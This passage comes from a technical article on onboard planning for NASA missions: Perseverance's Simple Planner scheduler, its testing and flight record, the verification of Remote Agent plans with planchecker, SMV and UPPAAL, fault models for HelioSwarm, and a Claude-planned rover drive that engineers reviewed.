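- its priority, and whether it is mandatory or optional
- the period in which it may run
- its predicted duration and energy use
- the equipment it needs, including any parts that must be warm
- its dependencies on other activities

The file also sets limits for the whole plan, such as the minimum battery charge and the charge that must remain when the next plan starts.

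Operators need to word the dependencies between activities carefully. Suppose a drive must follow a set of pictures, the pictures must follow a test of the arm, and the arm test runs so long that no time is left for the pictures. If the operator has written that the pictures must be "finished", the drive waits for pictures that will never be taken, and the rover does neither. If the operator has written "finished or not scheduled", the rover skips the pictures and drives. Parjan and Gaines tested both versions in chains of four activities. The looser condition kept the activities in order without letting one failure cancel everything after it.

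Another test showed that a condition can differ from its plain English reading. An activity was to run only if another activity, X, had not been scheduled, and X did not exist in the plan. The software treats any condition about an activity missing from the current plan and the previous two plans as false, even a negative condition, so the activity did not run. This was the specified behavior, but a reviewer who did not know the rule would have expected the activity to run. The requirements therefore called for ground tools to present dependencies at a higher level, so that operators did not have to assemble the conditions themselves.

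### How far this is commanding by goals

Most of the plan file consists of activities that people have already chosen. The team told the scientists that the software adjusts the times, but "YOU control the content (as always)" (Waldram, 2025, *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*). The planner therefore cannot replace a failed picture with a different one, and it does not choose the rover's route. The drives that NASA (2026) describes as planned with generative AI were a separate demonstration.

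However, some entries are goals in the full sense. The rover must maintain a minimum battery charge, but operators do not specify how. Similarly, an activity needs its motors at a certain temperature, and the planner determines when to switch on the heaters.

A 2022 JPL presentation describes two more features the designers considered. With "switch groups", the planner would choose between versions of an activity that used different amounts of resources. It would also lengthen "expanding" activities if resources allowed. Waldram lists both among the features that the mission never switched on, along with preferred times and the more complex dependencies. In each case, the expected benefit did not justify the work of testing the feature and preparing operators to use it.

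### One pass in priority order

The planner has two parts, a scheduler and a plan controller. Gaines, Chien and colleagues (2022), in *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover*, call the first a "priority-first non backtracking scheduler". It works roughly as follows:

1. Take the activity with the highest priority that does not yet have a place in the schedule.
2. Find the times when its permitted period, its dependencies, the equipment and the available energy would all allow it to run, including any heating and time awake that it needs.
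3. Put it at one of those times. If there are none, leave it out.
4. Go on to the next activity, without moving any that already have a place.

Computer scientists call such a method greedy, because it makes the best available choice at each step and never reconsiders it.

Heating makes the second step difficult. Motors take longer to warm up early in the day, when Mars is colder. Two activities that use the same part of the rover can share one period of heating, so the heating an activity needs depends on which activities are scheduled next to it. The scheduler simplifies the problem by treating temperatures as constant within ten-minute intervals.

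The energy an activity requires also depends on when the rover sleeps. The rover usually naps several times a sol, and most activities require its computer to be on. An activity scheduled right after another may keep the rover awake only a few extra minutes, but the same activity in the middle of a nap would require it to wake up and shut down again.

The scheduler runs when a new plan starts, when the rover wakes, when an activity fails or ends much earlier or later than expected, and at regular intervals while the rover is awake. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) reports between 5 and 55 runs per sol in flight, averaging about 16.

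Each scheduler run takes time. If the scheduler started at 12:00 and scheduled a picture for 12:00, the start time would have passed before the schedule was ready. The software therefore uses a commit window, a short period starting at the present in which the scheduler may not place new activities. Once an activity's start time falls within this window, the activity is committed and the plan controller takes over.

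The plan controller checks once a second whether a scheduled activity can start. It can pull the activity forward if the rover is idle and the conditions are met, or push it later if an earlier activity is still running or a motor is still cold. If the delay becomes too long, the controller vetoes the activity and returns it to the scheduler, which looks for another time. Shifting an activity takes much less computing than generating a new schedule.

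### When a drive ends early

Suppose a plan contains a drive expected to take 90 minutes, a set of pictures to follow it (20 minutes), and an optional film of dust devils (15 minutes). All numbers in this example are invented. The battery must be at 60 per cent or more when the next plan takes over. With only the drive and the pictures, the scheduler predicts 60.5 per cent. The film would use one percentage point, so the scheduler leaves it out.

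The rover reaches its destination at 12:05, 25 minutes early, which saves three percentage points of charge:

1. The early finish triggers a new run of the scheduler.
2. The commit window is two minutes, so the scheduler can place the pictures no earlier than 12:07.
3. It predicts that the rover will now have 63.5 per cent of its charge left, which is enough for the film. It places the film directly after the pictures.
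4. The scheduler finishes within a minute. The plan controller finds that the drive has finished and the rover is idle, so it pulls the pictures forward to 12:06.
5. When the pictures end at 12:26, it pulls the film forward by a minute as well.
6. With nothing left to do, the rover goes to sleep at 12:41.

The table compares this with a master sequence that allows an hour for heating and two hours for the drive.

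| Activity | Master sequence | First onboard schedule | What the rover does with the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat the motors | 10:00–11:00 | 10:20–11:00 | 10:20–11:00 |
| Drive | 11:00–12:05, then idle until 13:00 | 11:00–12:30 | 11:00–12:05 |
| Take pictures | 13:00–13:20 | 12:30–12:50 | 12:06–12:26 |
| Film dust devils | Not included | Left out | 12:26–12:41 |
| Go to sleep | 13:20 | 12:50 | 12:41 |

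With the planner, the rover makes an extra observation and still goes to sleep 39 minutes earlier than it would with the master sequence.

If the drive had run late instead, the controller would have delayed the pictures. The operators would have needed to give the pictures a long enough period to allow for the delay.

### Giving up search for a time limit

A greedy scheduler can miss a plan that would satisfy every request. Suppose a one-hour rock survey has the highest priority and may start at any time between 10:00 and 13:00. A half-hour picture has a lower priority and must start at 10:00 because of the light. If the scheduler puts the survey at 10:00, it has to leave out the picture. A planner that could backtrack would move the survey to 10:30 and include both.

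The operators can get the same result by raising the picture's priority or by not letting the survey start before 10:30. The ground system includes a scheduler and a simulator of the flight software, and Moffi and colleagues say that it produces about 25 schedules in each planning session. Some of the search that Remote Agent did in space therefore now happens on Earth, where people can examine the result and change the inputs, though they cannot do this for the schedules that the rover makes after something unexpected happens. Moffi and colleagues write that Simple Planner "is not an optimal planner" and that it was acceptable to leave some resources unused.

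In exchange, the developers could set a limit on the work in each run. Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, gives a formula for the number of steps, which has the form

an + bn² + cn³

where n is the number of activities, and a, b and c depend on such things as the number of heating periods. If those stay the same, doubling the number of activities multiplies the work by at most eight. By comparison, 20 activities can be arranged in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders, and a planner that backtracks may have to try many of them. The greedy scheduler tries only one.

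The team also proved that the scheduler always stops, by showing that the input limits the amount of work in each part. An early version searched for the time to begin heating by repeated approximation. The analysis helped persuade the team to replace this search with a table lookup, which always takes the same number of steps.

Even with a limit on steps, the scheduler's run time can vary because it shares a slow processor with the rest of the flight software. If its priority were too low, each run would take longer and the commit window would have to grow. Too high a priority could starve other programs of processor time, as EO-1's planning software once did. The team gave the scheduler a fairly high priority but restricted how often it could run. Reich and Chien say that leaving out backtracking keeps each run below an estimated 30 seconds, with 60 seconds as a firmer limit. Remote Agent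 needed far longer, though on an older processor and for a different problem, and its search could run out of time.

The team made a similar trade-off with the commit window, which has a fixed length on the rover. The team had developed a way to predict how long each scheduler run would take and adjust the window to match. This would have wasted less time, but the team judged that the gain was not worth the extra code and testing. The plan controller recovers some of the lost time by moving activities earlier when the scheduler finishes early.

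This design makes the scheduler predictable, but the rover's activities during a sol are much less so. Reich and Chien warn that small differences in temperature, energy or the length of an activity can change the structure of the schedule, and it can change again each time the scheduler runs. Engineers cannot know in advance exactly what the rover will do, but they can explain it afterwards. The rover sends down a summary of each schedule and the conditions it started from, and a program on the ground runs the same scheduling code from those conditions and records every step. On EO-1, engineers could replay a repair only if they could recreate its starting conditions.

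### Testing with plans that had run on Mars

JPL had hoped to start using Simple Planner 90 days after landing, but it paused the project from April 2020 to May 2022. The delay helped the testers because most tests of the first version took place in spring 2022, when Perseverance had been working on Mars for more than a year and the team had hundreds of real plans to learn from.

Parjan and Gaines divided the planner's behaviour into 154 requirements and tested them in 32 groups called verification activities. Reich and Chien later counted 139 requirements and software guidance items, 35 activities and 182 test cases. The later count has more activities but fewer requirements, so the two counts must be based on different definitions.

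Most of the tests checked one ability at a time, such as waking the rover, handing over to a new plan or stopping an activity that ran too long. The tests of CASPER on EO-1 had relied more on varying whole scenarios. Reich and Chien thought that approach was not enough for Perseverance because the rover was more complex than the satellite, and its surroundings and activities were less predictable.

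One group of tests covered the limit on how many activities the scheduler handles at once. To reduce its work, the scheduler considers only part of the plan file and takes in more activities as others finish. JPL had planned this feature for the second release, but trials of the whole system showed that plans for several sols needed more activities than expected, so the team moved it to the first. In one test, the engineers set the limit to ten and gave the scheduler a plan in which one activity's permitted time had already passed. The scheduler correctly ignored that activity and took in the eleventh, so the expired activity did not use up one of the ten places.

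The team also converted plans from sols 100 to 600 into the new format and ran them in simulation under the planner's control. For a series of long drives between sols 385 and 410, it compared the distances the rover could have covered with each method. The converted plans gave the tests realistic temperatures, durations and combinations of activities. The team therefore decided that it did not need formal Monte Carlo tests, which draw their conditions at random, although such tests would have been critical if the planner had been in use from landing.

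That decision is reasonable for ordinary sols. But people had written the old plans with fixed times and large margins, and the planner was meant to allow more ambitious ones. Replaying the old plans is weaker evidence of how the planner would handle combinations that nobody would have attempted before.

Parjan and Gaines counted 57 anomalies in the tests. Engineers either corrected the software or gave operators a new flight rule to avoid the situation. Several of the critical anomalies concerned heating. When the rover goes to sleep, a separate unit takes over control of the heaters from the main computer, so a heating period that overlaps a nap involves both. An interrupted warm-up is also hard to model, because a sensor does not show how far the heat has spread into the mechanism. The engineers tested such cases by changing the simulated temperatures and the heating tables to force particular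 scheduling decisions.

Remote Agent's deadlock makes model checking relevant to the On Board Planner, whose two parts also run concurrently. Parjan and Gaines write that Perseverance's flight software developers drew on formal methods from Curiosity, including model checking. For the On Board Planner, Chien lists automatic code analysis and checks for memory errors, but not model checking. He describes the mathematical work on the scheduler as "informal methods". The proof that the scheduler stops does not cover how it exchanges messages with the plan controller.

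### Three trials on Mars

Tests on a nearly identical rover on Earth began in July 2022. The planner first controlled Perseverance itself in three trials between May and July 2023:

- **About 30 minutes:** it started dummy activities early and late, stopped some that ran too long, and shut itself off. Nothing on the rover moved.
- **Sleep and communication:** it put the rover to sleep, woke it, worked around contacts with Earth and heated parts of the rover both awake and asleep. The activities were still dummies.
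- **One full sol:** it carried out real engineering and science activities.

Remote Agent's team had also wanted to begin with a gentle test but had to skip it when time ran out. Perseverance's team could wait because the rover was working well under the old method.

In July 2023, JPL also held seven training sessions with more than ten hours of material, and over 150 staff completed them before the planner went into use. In August, the operations team spent almost two weeks on a full rehearsal, in which it planned a sol, ran the plan on the Earth rover and used the results to plan the next sol. The rehearsal met all of its listed objectives except one, heating that continued from one plan into the next, which it met only in part.

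The mission introduced the planner in two releases. In the first, activities could start early or late and take more or less time, but had to stay in the same order. The second release let the planner reorder activities within the operators' constraints and add optional ones. For about the first six months, a specialist called the OBP Chair joined the daily planning to explain the software's behaviour. The mission then passed those duties to other engineers.

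Waldram says that operators came to trust the planner once they were used to writing constraints and had seen it save time and energy. Waldram worked on the rollout, but the mission's decisions support this view. Managers relaxed the first release's restrictions, eliminated the specialist role and left the planner in control during sample collection, some of the rover's most valuable work.

### Two years in control

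JPL's published totals show how much the mission has used the planner:

| | 29 January 2025 | 25 September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | 257 | 384 | Over 400 |
| Sols covered | 429 | 656 | Over 700 |
| Activities | 7,810 | 11,864 | Over 12,000 |
| Distance driven | 13 km | 17.4 km | Over 20 km |
| Rock cores | 4 | 8 | Over 10 |

The last column comes from *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien 2026), the abstract of a later talk with the same title. By September 2025, the mission had returned to master sequences while the Sun was between Earth and Mars in late 2023 and for a flight software update, but no anomaly had forced it to do so.

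These totals are good evidence that the planner is dependable, but they don't measure how much it helped, since the rover would also have driven and taken pictures under the old method. Verma, Maimone and colleagues give more specific evidence in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission*. They work with the rover's wheels and arm, although one of them, Stephen Kuhn, also helped develop the planner.

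Verma and colleagues describe one case from sol 1250, near the coldest time of the year. The motors in the wrist of the rover's arm took nearly 30 minutes longer to warm up than expected from any model or past experience. A master sequence would have tried to move the arm at the planned time, and the activity would have failed. Activities had failed this way eight times between sols 142 and 777. The planner waited until the motors were warm, and the later activities had enough slack to absorb the delay. Verma and colleagues estimate that this saved two rounds of planning.

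Here the rover benefited from having the temperature requirement as well as the command, but it also needed the slack in the permitted period. With the same requirement and a narrower period, it would not have done the arm activity.

The planner also helped when activities failed. On sols 942 and 947, fault protection stopped the rover while it was collecting a sample. The plan file specified which later activities depended on that one, so the planner cancelled their heating and let the rover sleep. Each time, this saved about 1,000 watt-hours, nearly 40 per cent of the battery's capacity. The rover finished collecting the sample on the third attempt, in a three-sol plan that also had room for a drive of more than 300 metres. Verma and colleagues think that with master sequences the team would have needed a sol for recharging and three more weekday planning sessions to reach the same point.

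Drives also became longer because they could start earlier and end later. From October 2023 to September 2024, this added nearly 800 metres in total and up to 75 metres in a single drive.

Chien also reports that the quality of some observations improved. SHERLOC, an instrument that looks for organic compounds, works best within a narrow range of temperatures. Under the old method, operators had to allow for the coldest likely conditions, so they often heated it too much. With the planner, heating can begin later on a warm day, and the observation can start as soon as the instrument is ready. But Waldram cites SHERLOC as an instrument that tolerates flexible heating poorly, because its lowest and highest permitted temperatures are close together. Both can be true if operators restrict how far the planner can move SHERLOC's heating and observations.

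### How much more science?

In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, starting with sol 1319, Chien found that 96 per cent of optional activities ran successfully. They added about 7.7 per cent to the rover's other activities. Scientists have used optional activities for atmospheric observations, such as films of dust devils, which they like to repeat daily if there is room.

The 96 per cent partly reflects how cautious the operators were. If nearly every optional activity fits, the rover could probably have done more. The scientists working on Spirit and Opportunity, by contrast, requested too much. The 7.7 per cent is closer to a measure of benefit, but it may include observations that would have fitted into a fixed sequence, and it does not account for how much each observation was worth.

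Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports a paper's finding that the planner had increased Perseverance's science productivity by more than 10 per cent. The magazine's summary does not define productivity or identify the baseline, and the figure could depend heavily on both. A comparison with the sols before October 2023 would mix the planner's effect with changes in terrain, season and scientific work. Simulating the same sols with master sequences would avoid that problem but would need assumptions about what operators would have requested.

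Verma and colleagues explain that such a simulation is difficult because the alternative path is "nearly impossible to project accurately". A rover that starts the day with more charge can attempt a longer plan, and a drive that goes further changes what scientists ask for the next day. After a few sols, the actual and alternative histories have little in common. The 10 per cent figure may be right, but without a baseline it is not enough to determine precisely how much the planner contributed.

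This figure is separate from the planner's energy savings, which Verma and colleagues calculate were also about 10 per cent of all the energy the rover's generator produced in the planner's first year. Only about half of those savings went into additional or faster work.

Simple Planner was earlier projected to shorten the rover's main mission by about 70 sols. Nobody could test this, because the planner did not go into use until the mission's first extension.

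### What went wrong in flight

By March 2025, the mission had filed 25 anomaly reports related to Simple Planner, out of 159 in all since October 2023. The team counted anything connected with the new way of working, and people on the ground caught many more of these problems than occurred on the rover. Six reports concerned activities that had failed. Waldram splits them by cause, dividing one report between two causes:

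| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| Heating information for the planner | 3.5 |
| The planner's flight software | 1.5 |
| The process for using a ground tool | 1 |

In one of the software cases, the planner did not schedule an activity, partly because of its code. In the other, operators started a plan by relaying it through an orbiter, an unusual method that exposed a flaw and made the software reject the plan file.

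The heating problems came mainly from the planner's model of the rover. The team had to produce heating data for the new method with different scripts and procedures. These were not fully automatic, so people had to check the results by hand and sometimes missed mistakes. The team already knew about this weakness because heating had also caused trouble in the tests, but testing had only reduced it.

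The planner's record resembles EO-1's, where wrong models were the most common type of error. A scheduler that works correctly can still start heating too late if its model has the wrong warm-up time.

### Windows that are too narrow

Master sequences had a margin built into every activity. The planner removes much of that margin to save time, so operators now have to decide how much freedom each activity needs.

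Chien calls a plan brittle if a small delay can prevent one of its activities. In an invented example, an instrument must start between 10:00 and 10:10, and warming it should take 40 minutes, so the planner wakes the rover and starts heating at 9:20. If the warm-up takes 55 minutes, the instrument is not ready until 10:15 and the rover misses the observation. If the start window were an hour long, the same delay would do no harm.

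To address this problem, JPL's ground software now adds a helper activity whenever a heated activity has less than 15 minutes of flexibility. The helper starts 20 minutes earlier, so the heating is more likely to finish in time. This uses up some of the energy that the planner was meant to save, because the rover wakes earlier, heats the instrument when the air may be colder and keeps it warm for longer.

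Operators must also keep earlier activities from delaying later ones. If a drive has to start by 13:00 and the rover is still taking pictures at 12:55, it could miss the start time. To prevent this, operators can set a cutoff time at which the planner stops the pictures, leaving enough time to put the camera away. Chien suggests that software could warn of such problems if it had a model of how likely each activity was to run late.

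Operators sometimes have to prevent the planner from saving energy. The arm that handles samples has a heater, and switching it on or off puts an extra mechanical load on the arm. This load can upset the force measurements and even damage the arm, so operators have to force the rover to stay awake across several activities, which Waldram calls "unnatural" for the software.

Nor has daily planning become as quick as JPL had hoped. The aim was five hours, but the average was 6.5 in early 2025.

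### Energy that operators cannot plan to use

The energy the planner saves is of little use once the battery is full. To avoid overcharging the battery, the software keeps the rover's computer on to use up the surplus. Verma and colleagues estimate that this consumed about 5 per cent of the generator's output in the first year, more than twice the energy the rover used for driving.

Much of the problem comes from the ground model. Operators cannot approve a plan if the predicted charge falls below a set minimum, and the model underestimates the battery's charge. In the first year, the rover's lowest actual charge was more than 12 percentage points above the permitted minimum. That unused energy was enough for almost two hours of driving, or more than 200 metres. Of 45 three-sol weekend plans, 35 ended with the battery above 90 per cent.

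Moving decisions to the rover has therefore not removed the caution that JPL found in planning for Curiosity. The planner responds to the battery's actual charge, but it can only use the energy for activities that people have put in the plan, and people still use a pessimistic energy model to choose them. Including optional activities and using a more accurate model both help.

The robotic operations team also wants to let the rover drive until the battery reaches the limit, instead of stopping at a time calculated on Earth. The team believes this could allow much more than a kilometre of driving in a weekend. By September 2024 it had tried only one weekend plan of the kind Simple Planner's designers imagined, a planned drive of nearly 800 metres over two sols. A fault stopped the drive on the first sol, before the rover had begun to steer itself.

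## What explicit goals and models allow people to check

A goal-based planner's goals, domain model and finished plan are written down, so people can check each one. The table uses the asteroid pictures from Remote Agent's flight to show how these checks differ.

| What someone inspects | Example | Question it can answer | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Take pictures of this asteroid | Is this what the mission wants? | The planner may find no way to do it |
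| Domain model | The spacecraft must point steadily while the camera takes pictures | Does the spacecraft really work like this? | Rules that are each correct may conflict |
| Plan | Turn at 09:00, take pictures from 09:15 to 09:45 | Do these activities obey the rules? | The rules may be wrong, and the next plan will be different |

An engineer can read a short list of goals in a minute, but needs software to check hundreds of timing constraints or a plan with more than a hundred tokens.

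### Turning planning rules into database queries

Smith and colleagues point out that nobody on the ground could intervene between Remote Agent's planner finishing a plan and the executive starting it. The testers therefore wanted to check every plan their tests produced, which was too much work to do by hand. Feather and Smith built a tool for this called planchecker, which they describe in *Automatic Generation of Test Oracles*. A test oracle is a program that decides whether the result of a test is correct. Planchecker did this by checking whether a plan obeyed the planner's rules.

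Martin Feather, who was not a planning specialist, had found in 1997 that he could check spacecraft design documents quickly by loading them into a database and writing the properties he cared about as queries. Planchecker did the same with plans. One of the planner's rules, for example, required every idle period in the ion engine's schedule to have a period of thrust immediately before it and another immediately after it. Planchecker turned this into two queries. The one about the thrust afterwards was essentially

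∀x [idle(x) → ∃y (thrust(y) ∧ meets(x, y))]

This means that for every idle period x in the plan, there is a period of thrust y that starts exactly when x ends.

In an invented example, a plan has thrust from 08:00 to 10:00, an idle period from 10:00 to 11:00, and more thrust from 11:05. The query about thrust before the idle period succeeds, but the query about thrust after it fails because no thrust starts at 11:00. Because the queries are separate, the engineer can see which half of the rule the plan broke.

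Checking a plan is much easier than making one, because the checker only compares activities that are already in the plan. With 10 idle periods and 11 periods of thrust, the query above needs at most 110 comparisons.

The model had more than 200 timing constraints, counting each condition in a rule separately, and engineers kept changing them. Feather and Smith therefore automated the translation with a program that could turn any rule in the planner's language into a query. They translated the whole model again after each set of changes, and someone had to correct the result by hand only once.

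### Passing for the right reasons

The testers needed more detail than "pass" or "fail". A plan with no thrusting trivially satisfies every constraint on thrusting, so a pass doesn't show whether the planner handles those constraints correctly. Planchecker reported such cases separately, so the testers could see which constraints a set of plans had exercised. For constraints that did apply, it listed the activities that satisfied each one. It also listed any constraint that extended past the end of the plan, which the next plan would have to satisfy.

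Each plan also contained a rationale, a record of the constraints the planner had considered for each activity. Planchecker compared this record with its own findings. A mismatch could mean that the planner had produced a legal plan by accident, or that planchecker had overlooked a constraint. The comparison was particularly useful for finding planchecker's oversights, because a checker that misses errors produces the same reports as one that is checking good plans. Feather also put errors into real plans to see whether planchecker caught them.

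Ben Smith, the planning specialist of the two, used planchecker on thousands of test cases. A typical plan took about two minutes to check. He and Feather don't describe any specific planner error that it caught. They write that real faults in plans were "so few and far between" that when the tool raised many alarms during development, Feather took this as a sign that he had misunderstood something. Planchecker could not help when the planner ran out of time, because there was no plan to check.

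### Errors that the oracle shares with the model

Planchecker's queries came from the domain model, so any mistake in a rule was also in the query. If a rule allows two minutes for a camera to warm up but the camera needs ten, the planner schedules two minutes and the checker accepts it. Similarly, Planchecker could not detect the wrong turn durations in the planner tests, because a plan could obey every rule and still allow too little time for a turn.

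Smith found a partial remedy in writing requirements by hand as database queries. The planner's language was restrictive, so engineers sometimes had to break a simple requirement into several rules. The database's query language was more flexible, and a single query could often express the original requirement. Suppose the camera must never take pictures while the ion engine is operating, and the engineers write a rule for thrusting but forget one for starting up. Every query derived from their rules would succeed, but a separate query for pictures overlapping any engine activity would expose the gap.

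This works because someone has stated the requirement twice, in different ways. The safety monitor for the EO-1 satellite had the same advantage because its team wrote it without using the planner's model.

Pecheur's *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA* describes another check that used more than the planner's own rules. JPL researchers loaded about 60 logs of messages from Remote Agent's tests into a database and compared them with the flight rules and the expected flow of messages. Each query took about two minutes to run over all the logs, and every log passed. But like the tests themselves, this check could not reveal a deadlock that had not occurred during them.

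### Checking a Livingstone model with SMV

A model checker can examine the domain model itself for mistakes before a bad plan reveals them. Charles Pecheur's group at Ames, which had applied SPIN to the executive, worked with Reid Simmons of Carnegie Mellon University on a translator for the models used by Livingstone, Remote Agent's diagnostic program. The translator converts these models into the language of SMV, a model checker developed at Carnegie Mellon.

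Livingstone's models already gave each component a finite list of modes and conditions for moving between them, which is close to SMV's input format. The researchers could therefore translate a model directly, without the manual simplification that the executive's code had needed.

The engineer writes a property in Livingstone's own notation and the translator converts it for SMV. Pecheur gives an example about a heater, h1, and a temperature, t1:

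AG ((h1.mode = on) → (t1.temp = high))

AG means "at every point in every possible run". The property fails if the model can reach a state where the heater is on and the temperature is not high. SMV has no clock, so it cannot check whether the heater warms up in time for an observation.

The translator can also generate properties that look for contradictions. Each mode has a set of possible transitions, and for the model to work, the condition for exactly one of them must hold at each step. Suppose an open valve has two transitions:

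- If it receives a close command, its next mode is "closed".
- If it has no power, its next mode is "open".

Together, these two plausible rules require the valve to be both closed and open if a close command arrives while the power is off. The translator generates a property stating that the two conditions never hold together, and SMV searches for a state that violates it.

Developers at NASA's Kennedy Space Center used the translator on a Livingstone model of a plant that would make spacecraft propellant from the Martian atmosphere. They didn't have to write in SMV's language to check, for instance, that the plant could reach normal operation and recover from failures. SMV processed one version of the model, which had 10⁵⁰ states, in less than a minute.

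SMV can check so many states because it describes whole sets of them with logical conditions, whereas a program that visited them one by one could never finish. On the panel of switches, the condition "switch 1 is on" covers half the states. Any state in the plant model could also be reached in at most three steps, so SMV needed few rounds of calculation. In other systems the conditions can become too large to handle, so the number of states is a poor guide to how hard a model is to check.

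Pecheur does not name an error that SMV found in the plant model, but he reports an earlier experiment with the planner's modelling language, in which researchers translated a small model of a robot by hand for three model checkers. SMV took 0.05 seconds, while SPIN and Murphi took about 30. The researchers found several flaws that testing had missed, which Pecheur does not describe. The flaws are useful evidence that the method can find real mistakes, but the robot model was much simpler than the one that flew on Deep Space 1, and the translation left out all timing information.

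### Planner rules as timed automata

A planner's rules are largely about time, so researchers next tried a model checker that could represent it. Khatib, Muscettola and Havelund (2001), in *Verification of Plan Models Using UPPAAL*, worked out how to convert Remote Agent's kind of planning model into timed automata. A timed automaton is a diagram of nodes joined by arrows, with clocks that control when the system may follow an arrow. The conversion works as follows:

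| In the planner's model | In the timed automata |
|---|---|
| A timeline | One automaton with its own clock |
| A possible value on the timeline | A node |
| The longest permitted duration | A limit on the clock while the system is at the node |
| The shortest permitted duration | A condition on the arrow leaving the node |
| A rule linking two timelines | Two arrows that the automata must follow at the same moment |

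Khatib and colleagues illustrate this with a rover that collects a rock. The rover stays at its spacecraft for up to 10 units of time, drives to the rock in 5 to 20, and picks it up in 3 to 9. At the "pick up" node, the clock may not go above 9, and the rover cannot leave until the clock reaches 3. When the rover leaves that node, the rock changes from "at its location" to "with the rover".

The property they tested was

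E<> Rock.withRover

which asks whether any possible run leads to the rover having the rock. UPPAAL confirmed that one does and printed the steps: wait, drive, pick up, return. The question corresponds to a goal and the printed run to a plan. Remote Agent's planner, given the same goal, produced the same sequence of activities and calculated that the rover would have the rock after 8 to 39 units of time. The lower figure is 0 + 5 + 3, and the upper one is 10 + 20 + 9.

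An engineer can use such questions to look for mistakes in the rules. If a rule mistakenly required the rover to be holding the rock before driving to it, no run would reach the goal, and UPPAAL would report this. The engineer could also ask whether two activities that must never overlap can do so. If they can, a rule is missing.

UPPAAL searches differently from the planner, so it could also help test the planning engine. If UPPAAL finds a run that achieves a goal but the planner finds no plan, the problem is in the planner's search or in the translation.

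Khatib and colleagues do not report finding an error. Their translation covered only part of the planner's language, and they considered complete planning models "much too complex" to convert. Engineers would first have to simplify a full model, and the simplification could hide errors, as it could in the SPIN study.

Researchers still use timed automata to check planning problems. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (Wang and Abdulaziz, 2025) uses them to show that a problem has no solution. Checking a valid plan proves that the goals are achievable, but if the planner returns nothing, the goals may be impossible or the search may have stopped too early. A model checker therefore produces a certificate that no plan exists, and a separate program checks the certificate. Wang and Abdulaziz verified their translation into timed automata with a theorem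 prover, software for constructing and checking mathematical proofs. The program that checks the certificate has been verified in the same way.

### Correct parts that give a wrong answer

Pecheur argues that declarative models are easier to verify, partly because mission engineers can rely on a proven engine, as C programmers rely on a compiler, and concentrate on whether their model matches the spacecraft. The model is also already abstract, so a program can translate it for a model checker without simplifying it further.

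However, rules that are easy to read one at a time can be hard to understand together. Pecheur describes the planner's models as large numbers of tightly coupled constraints whose combined effects are difficult to grasp. The planner may produce an improper plan if a constraint is too weak, or find no plan if it is too strong. In the valve example, an engineer could approve both transitions and still miss the contradiction.

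Model checking answers this objection well, at least for models small enough to check, and it is practical because the models are declarative. Declarative models are therefore probably more useful to software that searches all their consequences than to people who read them.

A more serious objection is that a correct model and a correct engine can still produce a wrong answer together. For example, Pecheur notes that a planner's heuristics may miss a plan that exists, and Livingstone may fail to diagnose a fault because the sensors provide too little information. Checking the model alone would reveal neither problem. The engine and the model together were too large for model checkers, so Pecheur proposed a compromise he called analytic testing. Engineers would run the real engine with a simulated spacecraft, while a test program worked systematically through the possible faults and orders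 of events. His group planned to develop this for Livingstone.

The two patches to EO-1's scheduling algorithm after failures in orbit also make the comparison with a compiler look optimistic.

### Fault models for HelioSwarm

Engineers can also translate one model into another while they are still designing a spacecraft. NASA's *Integrating Model-Based Systems Engineering and Fault Management to Enable Autonomous Space Missions*, published in August 2026, describes how the contractor Qualtech Systems did this for HelioSwarm, a planned mission to study turbulence in the solar wind with one hub spacecraft and eight small satellites. Qualtech described the mission's subsystems and main requirements in SysML v2, a standard language for engineering designs, then translated this description into a model of how the parts could fail.

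Mission designers generated two standard kinds of analysis from the fault model. A failure modes and effects analysis lists the ways each part can fail and the consequences of each failure. A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. The software also recommended changes to the design, such as where to put sensors.

A simple fault tree, with invented figures, shows both the value of this and its weakness. Suppose a satellite loses contact if its antenna fails or if both of its radios fail, and each of these parts has a 1 per cent chance of failing independently. The chance of losing contact is then

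1 − 0.99 × (1 − 0.01²) ≈ 1.01 per cent

The second radio almost eliminates the risk from radio failures. But if both radios depend on a single power supply, which also has a 1 per cent chance of failing, the true figure is about 2 per cent. The software can account for this only if the design model includes the shared supply. Like planchecker, an analysis generated from a model misses whatever the model leaves out.

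NASA calls the HelioSwarm demonstration successful, but the project's leaders work for Qualtech. The account does not give the number of design errors found, and it describes lower costs only as a possibility. The model used early design information, and SFL Missions (2026) announced its contract to develop the eight small satellites only in March of that year, so there are no flight results to compare with the predictions. The work is good evidence that NASA is interested in using explicit fault models during design, but it did not involve model checking or an onboard planner.

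### A route planned by Claude

According to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the waypoints for two routes that Perseverance followed in December 2025 came from Claude, a family of AI models made by Anthropic. No human planner or domain model had produced these routes. JPL used Claude as a vision-language model, a neural network that works with images and text. Its output depends on a very large number of learned values, so engineers could not trace a waypoint back to a written rule the way they could trace a turn in Remote Agent's plan.

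Waypoints are fixed locations where the rover receives a new set of instructions. Human planners usually place them no more than 100 metres apart. For these drives, Claude analysed images from an orbiting camera and data on the ground's slope. It identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then generated a continuous path with waypoints.

Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that JPL engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, then criticised its draft and revised it. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format originally developed for Spirit and Opportunity.

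Before sending the commands to Mars, the engineers ran them through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, to make sure they were compatible with its flight software. NASA JPL says the team verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables. According to Anthropic, the mission uses this simulation every day, and it predicted the rover's positions and any hazards along the way. The number of variables indicates how detailed the simulation was, but not how many different conditions the team tried.

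JPL's release says Claude created the route "without the input of human route planners" and does not mention any changes to it. Anthropic reports that JPL engineers reviewed the plans and needed to make only minor changes. In one narrow corridor, ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly, so the rover's drivers split the route more precisely there. The two accounts are compatible if JPL meant only the first version of the route. But Anthropic has an interest in presenting the changes as minor, and neither account compares the original waypoints with the final ones.

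People with better pictures changed the corridor. A poor route can pass even a very detailed simulation if the simulation's map of the ground is wrong, so the human review added information that more variables could not.

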